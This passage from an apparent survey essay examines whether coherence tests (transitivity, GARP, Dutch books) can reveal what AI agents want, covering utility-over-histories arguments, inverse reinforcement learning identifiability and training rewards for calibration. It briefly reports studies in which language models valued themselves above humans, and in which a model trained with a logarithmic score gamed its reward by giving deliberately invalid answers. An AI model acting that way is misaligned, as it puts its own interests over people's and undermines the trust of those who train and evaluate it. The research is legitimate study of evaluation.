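This ranking is transitive, but redescribing options in this way removes every apparent violation of transitivity. If the description of each option includes the alternative the agent turned down, it appears in only one comparison, so preferences cannot form a chain, let alone a cycle. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

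He proposes two possible remedies. One is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other lets Maurice draw whatever distinctions he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing about them justifies a preference. If fear of looking cowardly is not a good reason to distinguish the two ways of staying at home, Maurice violates transitivity under either rule. Under the first, his preferences among the three options form a cycle. Under the second, he must be indifferent between the top and bottom of his ranking, which makes his preferences intransitive.

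Both remedies require a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Broome was criticising the moderate Humean, who follows David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself, but adds that preferences must be consistent with one another. Broome argues that the Humean can't hold both views, because the consistency requirement rules out no pattern of choices without a rule about which differences matter, and any such rule makes some preferences irrational by themselves. This also threatens the main attraction of coherence tests, that an evaluator could find a fault without first deciding what is worth wanting.

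James Dreier replied that Broome's rules are stricter than they need to be. He argued that Maurice may care about how an option relates to its alternative, whether or not anyone else thinks he should. We can ask Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home, with Rome as the alternative, to going mountaineering. On this view, his preferences are rational if he says yes and cares about the difference, but not if he simply hadn't noticed the cycle. The evaluator has to ask him because no choice could settle this, since staying at home becomes the cowardly option once he can go mountaineering.

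Mamou objects that Dreier's question can lead to the wrong answer. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for another reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home in every situation, so she answers Dreier's question differently from Maurice. Her choices still make as much sense as his. Dreier could ask her about every such comparison, but that would be a heavy burden on her and still wouldn't explain which features of the options matter to her.

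Mamou's own answer to Broome is that decision theory takes the description of the options as given and does not assess whether it is the right one. The Humean can therefore keep the consistency conditions and look for a separate theory of how agents represent their choices. This seems right as a defence of Humeans, but an evaluator has nothing to apply until someone supplies that theory.

A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice after making it, so it is better to ask which features matter before showing it the options, and then check whether its choices in new cases match its answer. For example, an agent that avoids taking the last apple out of politeness should also avoid taking the last pear.

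### Utility functions over whole histories

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed that any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function if the options are redescribed as complete histories of the world, including everything the agent does. The function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as it in fact would, and 0 to every other history. The agent is then certain to get 1, the highest possible utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that does nothing but twitch on the ground.

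This doesn't contradict the representation theorems, because Shah's utilities belong to whole histories and not to the options in a cycle.

Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI systems will look like expected-utility maximisers is weaker if every possible system can be described that way, because we can't predict what a system will do from that description alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about people. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or may have a utility function that rewards exactly that sequence of purchases. Both explanations fit the purchases, but only the first helps us predict the next one.

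Richard Ngo extended Shah's argument in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He considers an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility depends on the whole history, the agent may like round trips. Calling the $150 a waste requires assuming that utility depends only on the state of the world at each moment.

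Ngo has two objections to that assumption. The first is that it excludes some sensible goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world at any one time may not show whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Keeping a promise is another goal that depends on the past.

Ngo also points out that the traveller never returns to the same state, because she is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the journey. If those differences can matter to an agent, no series of choices can prove it incoherent, even when its utility depends only on states. People ignore such details when they judge one another, but no theorem requires an agent to. Ngo concludes that behaviour can be incoherent only relative to the features that people consider important. He later added that he was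 no longer confident his two definitions of coherence were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

The point about memory applies less to a language model that answers each question in a fresh session. It reads the same text each time and has no memory of earlier sessions, so it has no basis for treating the repeated options as different. If its answers still vary, the cause is randomness in how the system produces them. But two questions with different menus are different texts, so Sen's examples apply to language models as well as to people.

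### Simpler goals and wasted money

Grace accepts Shah's construction but thinks people infer too much from it. Coherence arguments could make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any kind impossible. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on the preferences it actually has, not only on those an observer could attribute to it.

Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the assistant's choices come from a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, with weights that change from one decision to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. An observer could still explain the same choices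 by saying that the assistant likes agreeing to things or enjoys talking to the sales bot.

Grace describes three ways such waste could make agents more coherent: the agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects the result to be a tidier version of the original preferences. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and she notes that people still make the Allais choices despite having had a very long time to improve.

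In the discussion of *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* on the forum LessWrong, Ngo replied that Grace hadn't explained what an internal preference is. When she tried to define one, she appealed to a tendency to favour certain outcomes, which an observer must again infer from behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. Health points are related to real health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points would make no progress.

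Shah thinks Grace's argument from coherence works if we assume that an agent cares about something and that what it cares about is fairly simple. He objected to inferring from intelligence alone that an agent cares about anything. Grace then distinguished weak goals, which influence some of an agent's decisions, from strong goals, which it pursues consistently, and suggested that coherence pushes agents from weak goals towards strong ones. Shah broadly agreed, though neither knew how strong the push would be.

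An evaluator can make her tests rule out some behaviour again without settling these questions, because she knows what the agent is for. That purpose gives her the aim from outside the choices that Sen said she would need. If the bank's agent should care only about the client's final wealth, it fails when a series of trades ends with the same investments and less cash. A preference for trading in circles doesn't excuse the loss, since the client didn't ask for that.

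### Which agent is answering?

A test also has to assume that the same agent made all the choices. This is seldom in doubt with people, but a language model can answer as a cautious pension adviser in one session and a day trader in the next. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency within it, since it isn't clear that answers from different roles should agree. But he still counts it as an inconsistency if a model contradicts itself when the tester paraphrases a question.

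The experiment on GPT-3.5 illustrates the reason for the difference. Besides rewording the prices, Chen and colleagues told the model to decide as someone of a particular age, gender or level of education. A pensioner and a student can reasonably want different investments, but rewriting "1 point = 2 units" as "0.5 points = 1 unit" gives nobody a reason to choose differently.

Many cases fall in between. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites four requirements for a rational agent, including invariance to irrelevant context. Deciding which context is irrelevant raises Broome's problem again. A test that lets any change in the prompt count as creating a new agent can never find a language model inconsistent, but one that lets no change count would fail a model for giving different advice to different clients. Even a remark about drinking coffee, which changed one model's stock forecasts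 despite having no bearing on them, might be relevant to a question about sleep.

One response is to make the dependence on prompts part of the definition of the agent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) treats a language-model agent as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over valuations, then measures how often changing the prompt reverses a ranking. These rates were low, between 0.015 and 0.031, but they apply to well-designed mechanisms, such as the rules of a good auction. In the moral trade-offs, by contrast, merely swapping two descriptions usually changed a model's ranking or its cycles, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that low rates on one task carry over to another.

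A role may also affect how consistent a model is within that role. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini a basic prompt or told it to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist. Each version divided budgets between two products in 100 sets of 25 rounds:

| Role | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99 | 0.916 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |
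| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |

Andrews cites this as evidence that roles substantially reduce compliance with GARP. The number of violations hardly supports that, since the basic version had almost as many as the economist role and more than the biotechnology expert role. The effect appears in the CCEI, which suggests that the violations became much more severe.

I would be wary of this result. The average of 0.127 is far below the 0.659 that simulated random choosers scored in the Dutch experiment. The price ranges may have differed, but it would be strange for a role to make a model much worse than random, and a mistake in recording or scoring the answers is a real possibility. Wen also credits Chen and colleagues with an average CCEI of 0.873 for GPT, but their standard tests gave at least 0.997. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of roles. I would treat Wen's result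 as a reason to test the bank's agent with the exact prompt it will use, not as an estimate of what roles generally do.

### Should one ranking cover every role?

Tan and colleagues doubt that rational-choice theory is the right standard for such systems, partly because, for many utility functions, finding choices that satisfy the axioms would take an impossible amount of computation. A system with limited time may do better by approximately maximising its utility function, even if its choices are somewhat inconsistent, than by perfectly maximising a simpler one.

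Tan and colleagues also argue that people mostly want AI systems to be tools, which need to be coherent only within a particular task. A person has different goals as a parent and as an employee, and a tool's goals depend on who is using it. Forcing one ranking on all of these contexts could do harm. Suppose an assistant scores 10 points for a typical savings question and 4 for a typical tax question, and maximises its total. It then gains by steering a client with a tax problem towards talking about savings. They suggest that an assistant should instead rank two outcomes only when they involve the same sequence of contexts, and have no preference between different sequences. This applies Thornley's idea about incomplete preferences and shutdown to ordinary changes of task.

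This proposal is a good reason not to demand a single ranking across roles, but it doesn't excuse contradictions within a role. An assistant is a bad tool if it advises the same client to switch from fund A to fund B, then from B to C, then from C back to A.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that a language model chooses anything. The model's outputs come from probabilities learned from data, and he argues that it neither commits to them nor acts for reasons. If he is right, it may be a mistake to blame a model for being irrational. The tests would still be useful, because a client who follows contradictory advice loses the same amount of money whether or not anyone chose to give it.

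Which answers should agree depends partly on who bears the losses. Suppose the bank runs one model as both a cautious adviser and a growth manager, and gives both roles the same information. The adviser puts the chance of a recession at 30% and the manager puts it at 15%. Their different attitudes to risk may justify different portfolios, but they don't change the chance of a recession. A trader could make a sure profit by betting with both. Each role may be coherent on its own, like the husband and wife who disagree, but the bank would bear the combined loss. The evaluator should therefore compare probabilities across the two roles and test attitudes to risk within each.

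## What an agent that passes is still free to do

If an evaluator has settled which options count as the same and an agent then passes every test, she still can't infer anything from the score about what the agent wants. She can learn more from the choices behind the score, but they usually fit several goals, which may lead to very different behaviour when the agent faces a new kind of choice.

### A kind agent and a cruel one

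An agent could be given 25 budgets to spend on medicine for a village or poison for its well. A kind agent that always spends everything on medicine would get a perfect CCEI of 1, and so would a cruel agent that always spends everything on poison, because each buys as much as it can of the one thing it cares about.

The kind and cruel agents can also score the same on the other tests. Given a pair of outcomes, the kind agent picks the one that leaves more villagers alive and the cruel agent picks the other, so neither agent's preferences form a cycle. Both state the same accurate probabilities, since accurate forecasts are as useful for harming villagers as for helping them. No trader can make a Dutch book against either agent, and their Brier scores are equal.

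An evaluator could fail the cruel agent for choosing dominated options only if she decided that more survivors are better. If she defines dominance by each agent's own preferences, both agents pass.

### Beliefs, risk, delay and unfamiliar situations

Coherent agents can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a fund's price has risen on ten days in a row, and three agents forecast the eleventh:

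| Belief before the first day | Chance of a rise on day 11 |
|---|---|
| The chance of a rise is the same every day, and could equally well be any number from 0% to 100% | 92% |
| Every day is like the toss of a fair coin | 50% |
| Exactly ten of the first 20 days will bring a rise | 0% |

All three agents update by conditionalization, so no trader can exploit them. With enough outcomes, an evaluator can tell which of them forecasts funds well. She can't do this for rare events such as a banking collapse, where an agent's forecast depends mostly on its starting beliefs.

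The tests also allow almost any attitude to risk. Consider a ticket that has a 50% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing. An agent whose utility is the amount of money will swap the ticket for any sure payment above $50. An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount will accept anything above $25, and one whose utility is the square of the amount will want more than about $71. All three agents satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

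Agents can differ even more in their attitudes to delay. An agent that values money 1% less for each year of delay will give up $90 today for $100 in ten years. One that values it 50% less for each year will give up only about 10 cents. Neither will plan to wait and then change its mind, but the second would be a bad choice to manage a 25-year-old's retirement savings.

Two agents with the same probabilities and utilities can still follow different decision theories and so disagree about Newcomb's problem, and a test that uses marbles or dice won't reveal the difference.

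Finally, an agent can behave differently in situations that the evaluator never sampled. Suppose the bank's AI agent is cautious with portfolios worth less than $1 million and gambles with larger ones. A single utility function can describe this, if each extra dollar adds less and less utility up to $1 million and more and more after that. An evaluator who asks only about small portfolios will see a cautious agent with a perfect score.

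### Many utility functions for the same purchases

The rice and beans example shows how much a few choices can leave open. In week 1, rice cost $2 a kilo and beans cost $1, and an agent with $9 bought 4 kilos of rice and 1 of beans. In week 2, the prices were swapped, and it bought 5 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. Now suppose that in week 3 both foods cost $1 a kilo and the agent has $6. Here are two utility functions that fit the first two purchases exactly, where r is kilos of rice and b is kilos of beans:

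| Utility | Purchase in week 3 |
|---|---|
| The smaller of 2r + b and r + 2b + 3 | 4.5 kilos of rice, 1.5 of beans |
| The smaller of 4r + 2b − 9 and r + 2b + 6 | 5 kilos of rice, 1 of beans |

We can use GARP to find every week 3 purchase that would be consistent with the first two. The week 1 bundle would cost $5 in week 3, so the agent must strictly prefer whatever it buys for $6 to that bundle. But if it buys 3 kilos of rice or less, it could have afforded the same food in week 1, when it chose the week 1 bundle instead, which is a contradiction. Any amount of rice above 3 kilos, up to the maximum of 6, satisfies GARP, so by Afriat's theorem some utility function fits all three purchases. The first two purchases therefore leave half of the agent's week 3 options open.

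More purchases would narrow the range of policies that fit an agent's choices, but they can't remove it where the evaluator has no nearby budgets to compare. The choices of an agent tested on small portfolios can therefore fit both a cautious and a reckless policy for large ones.

### A goal and a manner of pursuing it

Fitting a utility function requires assuming that the agent chooses what it prefers. Without that assumption, an observer can infer much less from the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a goal and a *planner*, a rule that turns any goal into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the goal and the planner from it.

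Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goal. Their one-line proof is that, for any goal, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. An assistant that inferred what someone wanted from behaviour alone could therefore make very serious mistakes. Whatever it did, some goal that fitted the evidence would make its actions at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

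The obvious reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed behaviour anyway.
- The agent wants only to do exactly what it does, and its planner picks the best action by that standard.
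- The agent wants to avoid doing what it does, and its planner always picks the worst action.

These explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, and any other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour.

Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation of an agent's behaviour. An agent that skilfully makes its client rich behaves exactly like one that wants the client to be poor and always picks the worst way of achieving it. Coherence tests can't distinguish the two agents, because both give the same answer to every question.

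Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less artificial example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or fold and let Bob have it. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold both tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win a large pot, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites, but each leads her to call.

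We could find out by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, assuming she wants the same thing in both cases and acts sensibly. If she were a computer program, we could also read her code, provided the variable names were accurate.

In the weaker part of their argument against simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann argue without proof that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify exactly how strong each human bias is. But a very long explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, as we might expect if goals and biases really do produce it. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on this step.

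They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. One modest assumption, that an agent isn't systematically defeating its own goal, is enough to rule out the reversed explanation.

### Which goals behaviour can identify

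We can learn much more about an agent's goal if we assume that the agent pursues it competently. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers goals from behaviour, have worked out how much more. They usually represent a goal as a *reward function*, which gives points for each action in each state, and assume that the agent maximises its total points, with later points counting for less.

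Some ambiguity remains even then. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, an agent that gets the same reward for everything could do anything at all and still be acting optimally. A less trivial case can arise when an agent trades. Suppose that points lose 10% of their value with each period of delay, and compare an ordinary goal, such as making money, with a goal that adds these points to it:

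| Action | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Press "buy" while holding cash | +9 |
| Keep the investment for another period | −1 |
| Sell the investment | −10 |

The extra points always cancel. If the agent buys and then sells in the next period, it gains 9 and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it buys and holds forever, it gains 9 and loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., which also adds up to 9. The agent therefore trades the same way under either goal.

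Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. Choose any number h(s) for each state s, and replace the reward r for each action a with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

β is the present value of a point received one period later, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In the trading example, β is 0.9, and h is 10 when the agent is invested and 0 when it holds cash. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that these changes are the only ones that leave behaviour unchanged. It holds when the environment and β are known and the agent chooses better actions more often, according to a standard formula.

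The ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same. But suppose the agent moves to a broker whose "buy" button is broken, so that pressing it costs a small fee and leaves the agent with cash. An agent that only wants money will soon stop pressing it, but an agent with the extra points will press it forever, because it gets 9 points each time without having to hold or sell anything. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that under all the standard models of how goals produce behaviour, an inferred goal works in the environment where the observer inferred it but may fail in a new one.

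Watching more trades at the first broker wouldn't help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, by watching an agent with the same goal in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates. This is why the broken button is useful. The agent's reaction to it shows whether the agent wanted the money or the extra points.

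An observer can still learn something useful from the agent's choices if she makes modest assumptions about it. If she knows the reward for one action in every state, as well as the agent's beliefs and discount rate, she can work out all the other rewards. If she knows the agent's goal, she can infer its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win the game, and inferred from where they served how likely they thought each serve was to succeed. They also report that Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve its route recommendations by 16% to 24%.

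However, an observer who makes wrong assumptions about an agent can misjudge its goal. Suppose an agent halves the value of money for each year of delay, so it takes $100 today over $180 next year. An observer who thinks it discounts by only 1% a year will conclude that it doesn't care much about money. Skalse and Abate prove that slight errors about the discount rate, or about how actions change the environment, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. People's discount rates also seem to change with the length of the delay, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies what an observer can infer in such cases.

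### Does a fitted utility function predict new choices?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that utility functions fit language models' choices better as the models grow, and concluded that the models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". But greater coherence evidently didn't guarantee better aims, since in some cases models valued themselves above humans or were hostile to particular people.

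Ajayi and colleagues object that we can nearly always fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether it extends to new ones. On their test with seven graded versions of each statement, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 kept the full order in these shares of comparisons:

| Version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
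| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the middle-sized model did best both with and without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. These results count against a simple link between size and coherence. However, Ajayi and colleagues caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

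When models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the stronger one 97% of the time on average, so the failures weren't due to confusion about which version was stronger. Consistency depended heavily on the subject. With reasoning on, the standard GPT-5.4 kept the full order in 90% of comparisons about life and species but only 10% of those about religion.

A model could also score 100% on this test by choosing the graded statement every time, however weak the version, because its choices would never move in the wrong direction. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices changed fairly little between versions. Only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically significant trend, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning. Reasoning also made significant trends less common at all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Ignoring small changes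 is reasonable when the other statement is far better or far worse, but some of the improvement from reasoning may come from choices that respond less to the changes.

Ajayi and colleagues also tried to predict choices directly, by fitting a simple curve to 80% of the pairings for each statement and applying it to the rest. Given one trial where the model chose the graded statement and one where it didn't, the curve gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time. When they shuffled the order of the versions, that figure fell to 66%.

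Both groups could therefore be right. A fitted utility function seems to capture the broad direction of a model's choices but not the order of options that are close together. The prediction test was also fairly easy, since the new pairings recombined statements from the old ones. An evaluator who wants to know how the bank's agent will treat a new kind of investment needs to test the agent on that kind of investment.

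### Do models try harder for what they prefer?

A person who prefers one outcome to another will usually work harder to get it. Researchers tested whether this is true of seven recent language models. They had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to its choices. Then they gave it writing tasks, such as persuasive essays and translations from Chinese, and told it that good work would bring about a particular outcome, drawn from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking. Three other language models judged which piece of writing was better.

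No model wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when its work would bring about an outcome it preferred. Even with 1,000 lives at stake, the models wrote no better than with nothing at stake. They could have done better, because telling them to try harder clearly improved their work. They also processed the information about outcomes, since they wrote worse when good work would fund something terrible, such as research into biological weapons.

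The models may not have believed that an essay could save 1,000 lives, although the researchers found little sign of such doubts in the models' written reasoning. The judges also assessed only the quality of writing, so the experiment doesn't show that stated preferences have no effect on behaviour. When the bank's agent chooses between two funds, its choice decides where the money goes, however little effort it makes. But an evaluator shouldn't assume that an agent will work towards an outcome just because it picks that outcome in a questionnaire.

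### What a pass still tells an evaluator

The tests do exclude a lot of behaviour. On a well-designed set of budgets, nearly every agent that chooses at random violates GARP. Even after an agent has passed, each of its choices limits what it can choose next without contradicting itself. In the rice and beans example, the first two purchases ruled out half the options in the third week.

Coherence also tends to go with accuracy. More coherent models made better forecasts of stock returns, and consistency checks predicted accuracy on questions from forecasting platforms. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues that trained a model to forecast real events and found that its probabilities also became more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency. Forcing forecasts to agree with each other doesn't reliably make them more accurate, so incoherence is more useful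 as a warning sign than as something to correct for its own sake.

A coherent agent's aims are also easier to infer. If an agent's choices contradict one another, an observer has to decide which to treat as mistakes. Andrews suggests using the tests as a first step. Once an agent passes, an evaluator can work out which beliefs and utility functions fit its choices and ask whether any of them are dangerous.

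The cruel agent would pass the first step and fail the second, because its record consists of 25 orders for poison. A mostly kind agent that ordered poison only once would be harder to catch by skimming its purchases. But if it bought the poison when poison was more expensive and medicine cheaper than in another round with the same budget, it would violate GARP, and the evaluator would know which purchases to look at.

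## Using the tests to train AI agents

If a test measures how badly an agent fails, developers can train the agent to fail it less. Coherence tests are easy to train on because they need no answer key, but this also means an agent can score perfectly without giving any useful answers. Training has worked best when the reward also depends on outcomes, or when the model imitates a calculation that is known to be correct.

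### A penalty without an answer key

Andrews proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Generate choice problems. A program makes up a batch of related events, budgets or portfolios.
2. Collect the model's answers, keeping the model in one role for the whole batch.
3. Compute a penalty that is zero only when some objective fits all the answers.

For probabilities, the penalty is the trader's guaranteed profit. For budgets it is one minus the CCEI, and for portfolios it is one minus the index E. The developer then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty.

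The program that wrote the questions already has data on how the events are related and what each bundle costs, so it can compute the penalty without waiting for outcomes. The penalties also change gradually with the answers, so training can reward small improvements that wouldn't change a pass-or-fail result. Andrews suggests training on several wordings of each problem and using a second model to look for problems the first gets wrong.

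However, the penalty can't show which answer is wrong. If a model gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance, the penalty is 0.1. It falls to zero whether the model changes its answers to 60% and 40% or to 100% and 0%. Andrews therefore describes the penalties' role as "measurement and regularization, not a standalone objective". Regularization means adding a term that discourages certain kinds of answer, while another signal, such as human ratings or real outcomes, rewards good ones. He doesn't train a model this way, so the evidence has to come from related methods.

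### Perfect scores for useless agents

A forecaster that is certain of one outcome passes the Dutch book test, however foolish the prediction. *Dutch Books for Language Models* gives the example of one that is sure all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Similarly, a buyer that spends everything on the first good satisfies GARP, and an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option makes transitive choices.

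To see what would rule out the forecaster, suppose tomorrow's return on a stock will fall in one of four ranges, with true probabilities of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. Here are four possible forecasts, with the Brier score averaged over the four ranges:

| Forecast | Guaranteed profit for a trader | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 0 | 0.3250 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0.1875 |
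| 17%, 37%, 37%, 17% | 0.02 | 0.1779 |
| 15%, 35%, 35%, 15% | 0 | 0.1775 |

The first forecaster can stay coherent on any combination of ranges by giving 100% to every event that includes the third range and 0% to every other event. Training a model only on the penalty would not favour the true probabilities over this forecast, and would even favour this forecast over the one in the third row, which is almost right. The Brier score ranks the forecasts sensibly, but it can't be calculated until the outcomes are known.

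A developer who combines the two has to decide how much weight to give the penalty. If the total is the Brier score plus the weighted penalty, the second forecast has a lower total than the third at any weight above 0.48, although it doesn't distinguish likely ranges from unlikely ones. The true probabilities have the lowest total at every weight, but a real model won't match them exactly, so the weight affects which mistakes it makes. Aguiar and Kashaev list the choice of weight among their objections to Andrews's proposal. They also worry that the penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, and cite a 2022 study by Felix Nitsch and colleagues which found that the CCEI is very sensitive to how researchers design the test.

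Better test design can catch some of the other useless agents. For example, changing the order of a list can expose a buyer that spends its whole $9 budget on whichever food comes first. In week 1, rice comes first and costs $2 a kilo, while beans cost $1. In week 2, beans come first and the prices are swapped. The buyer gets 4.5 kilos of rice and then 4.5 kilos of beans, each of which would have cost only $4.50 in the other week, so its CCEI is 0.5. Changing the order wouldn't catch an agent that always buys the Aspen Fund instead of the Birch Fund because of its name, but swapping the names could. If the agent preferred the fund itself for no good reason, the evaluator would need to know how the funds performed or what the client wanted.

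### Rewards that use outcomes

A common way to train reasoning models is to give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, which encourages guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that "I don't know" earns nothing under this rule, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who want their models to do well on those benchmarks therefore have a reason to train them to guess when they don't know the answer.

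Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is positive only when p is above 90%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state its confidence, and subtract a Brier penalty from the point for a correct answer. If the answer is right with probability p and the model reports q, its expected reward is

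p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

With the ordinary reward, if the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p, whatever confidence q it reports. With the new reward, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model reports q = p. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model reports 60% confidence and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

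Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model received only the Brier penalty, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Adding a point for correctness removes this incentive under the Brier score, but not always under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty for honest uncertainty is so large that a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right can expect a higher reward from giving a wrong answer on purpose.

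Damani and colleagues tested this on a simple task. Models saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. They could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score did this almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never gave a correct answer. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of only 0.02.

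Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets:

| | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | Calibration error, unfamiliar sets |
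|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on similar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training, while the Brier penalty roughly halved the error, to 0.21. That is still large, so the bank shouldn't assume that an agent trained on general knowledge will be calibrated about investments. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less, reducing its error on similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combined reward in a newer method that also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

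Training on outcomes can also improve coherence. When Damani and colleagues sampled several conflicting answers to a question, the trained model's confidence in them added up to about 100% on familiar questions, but often to more on unfamiliar ones. According to Andrews, training Chandak and colleagues' December 2025 forecasting model on outcomes reduced the profit a trader could make on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. This makes sense, because for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower (better) Brier score whatever happens, so a model that keeps lowering its score should tend to become more coherent.

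### Learning from examples of rational choice

Developers can also train a model to copy an agent that follows the axioms. In 2026 Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this using a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to work out how much the user cares about each of these features.

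Qiu and colleagues trained one version of the model on the user's actual choices and another on the recommendations of a program that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The program is often wrong in early rounds because there is too little data about the user. But its mistakes are reasonable given the evidence, whereas the user's choice may depend on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet.

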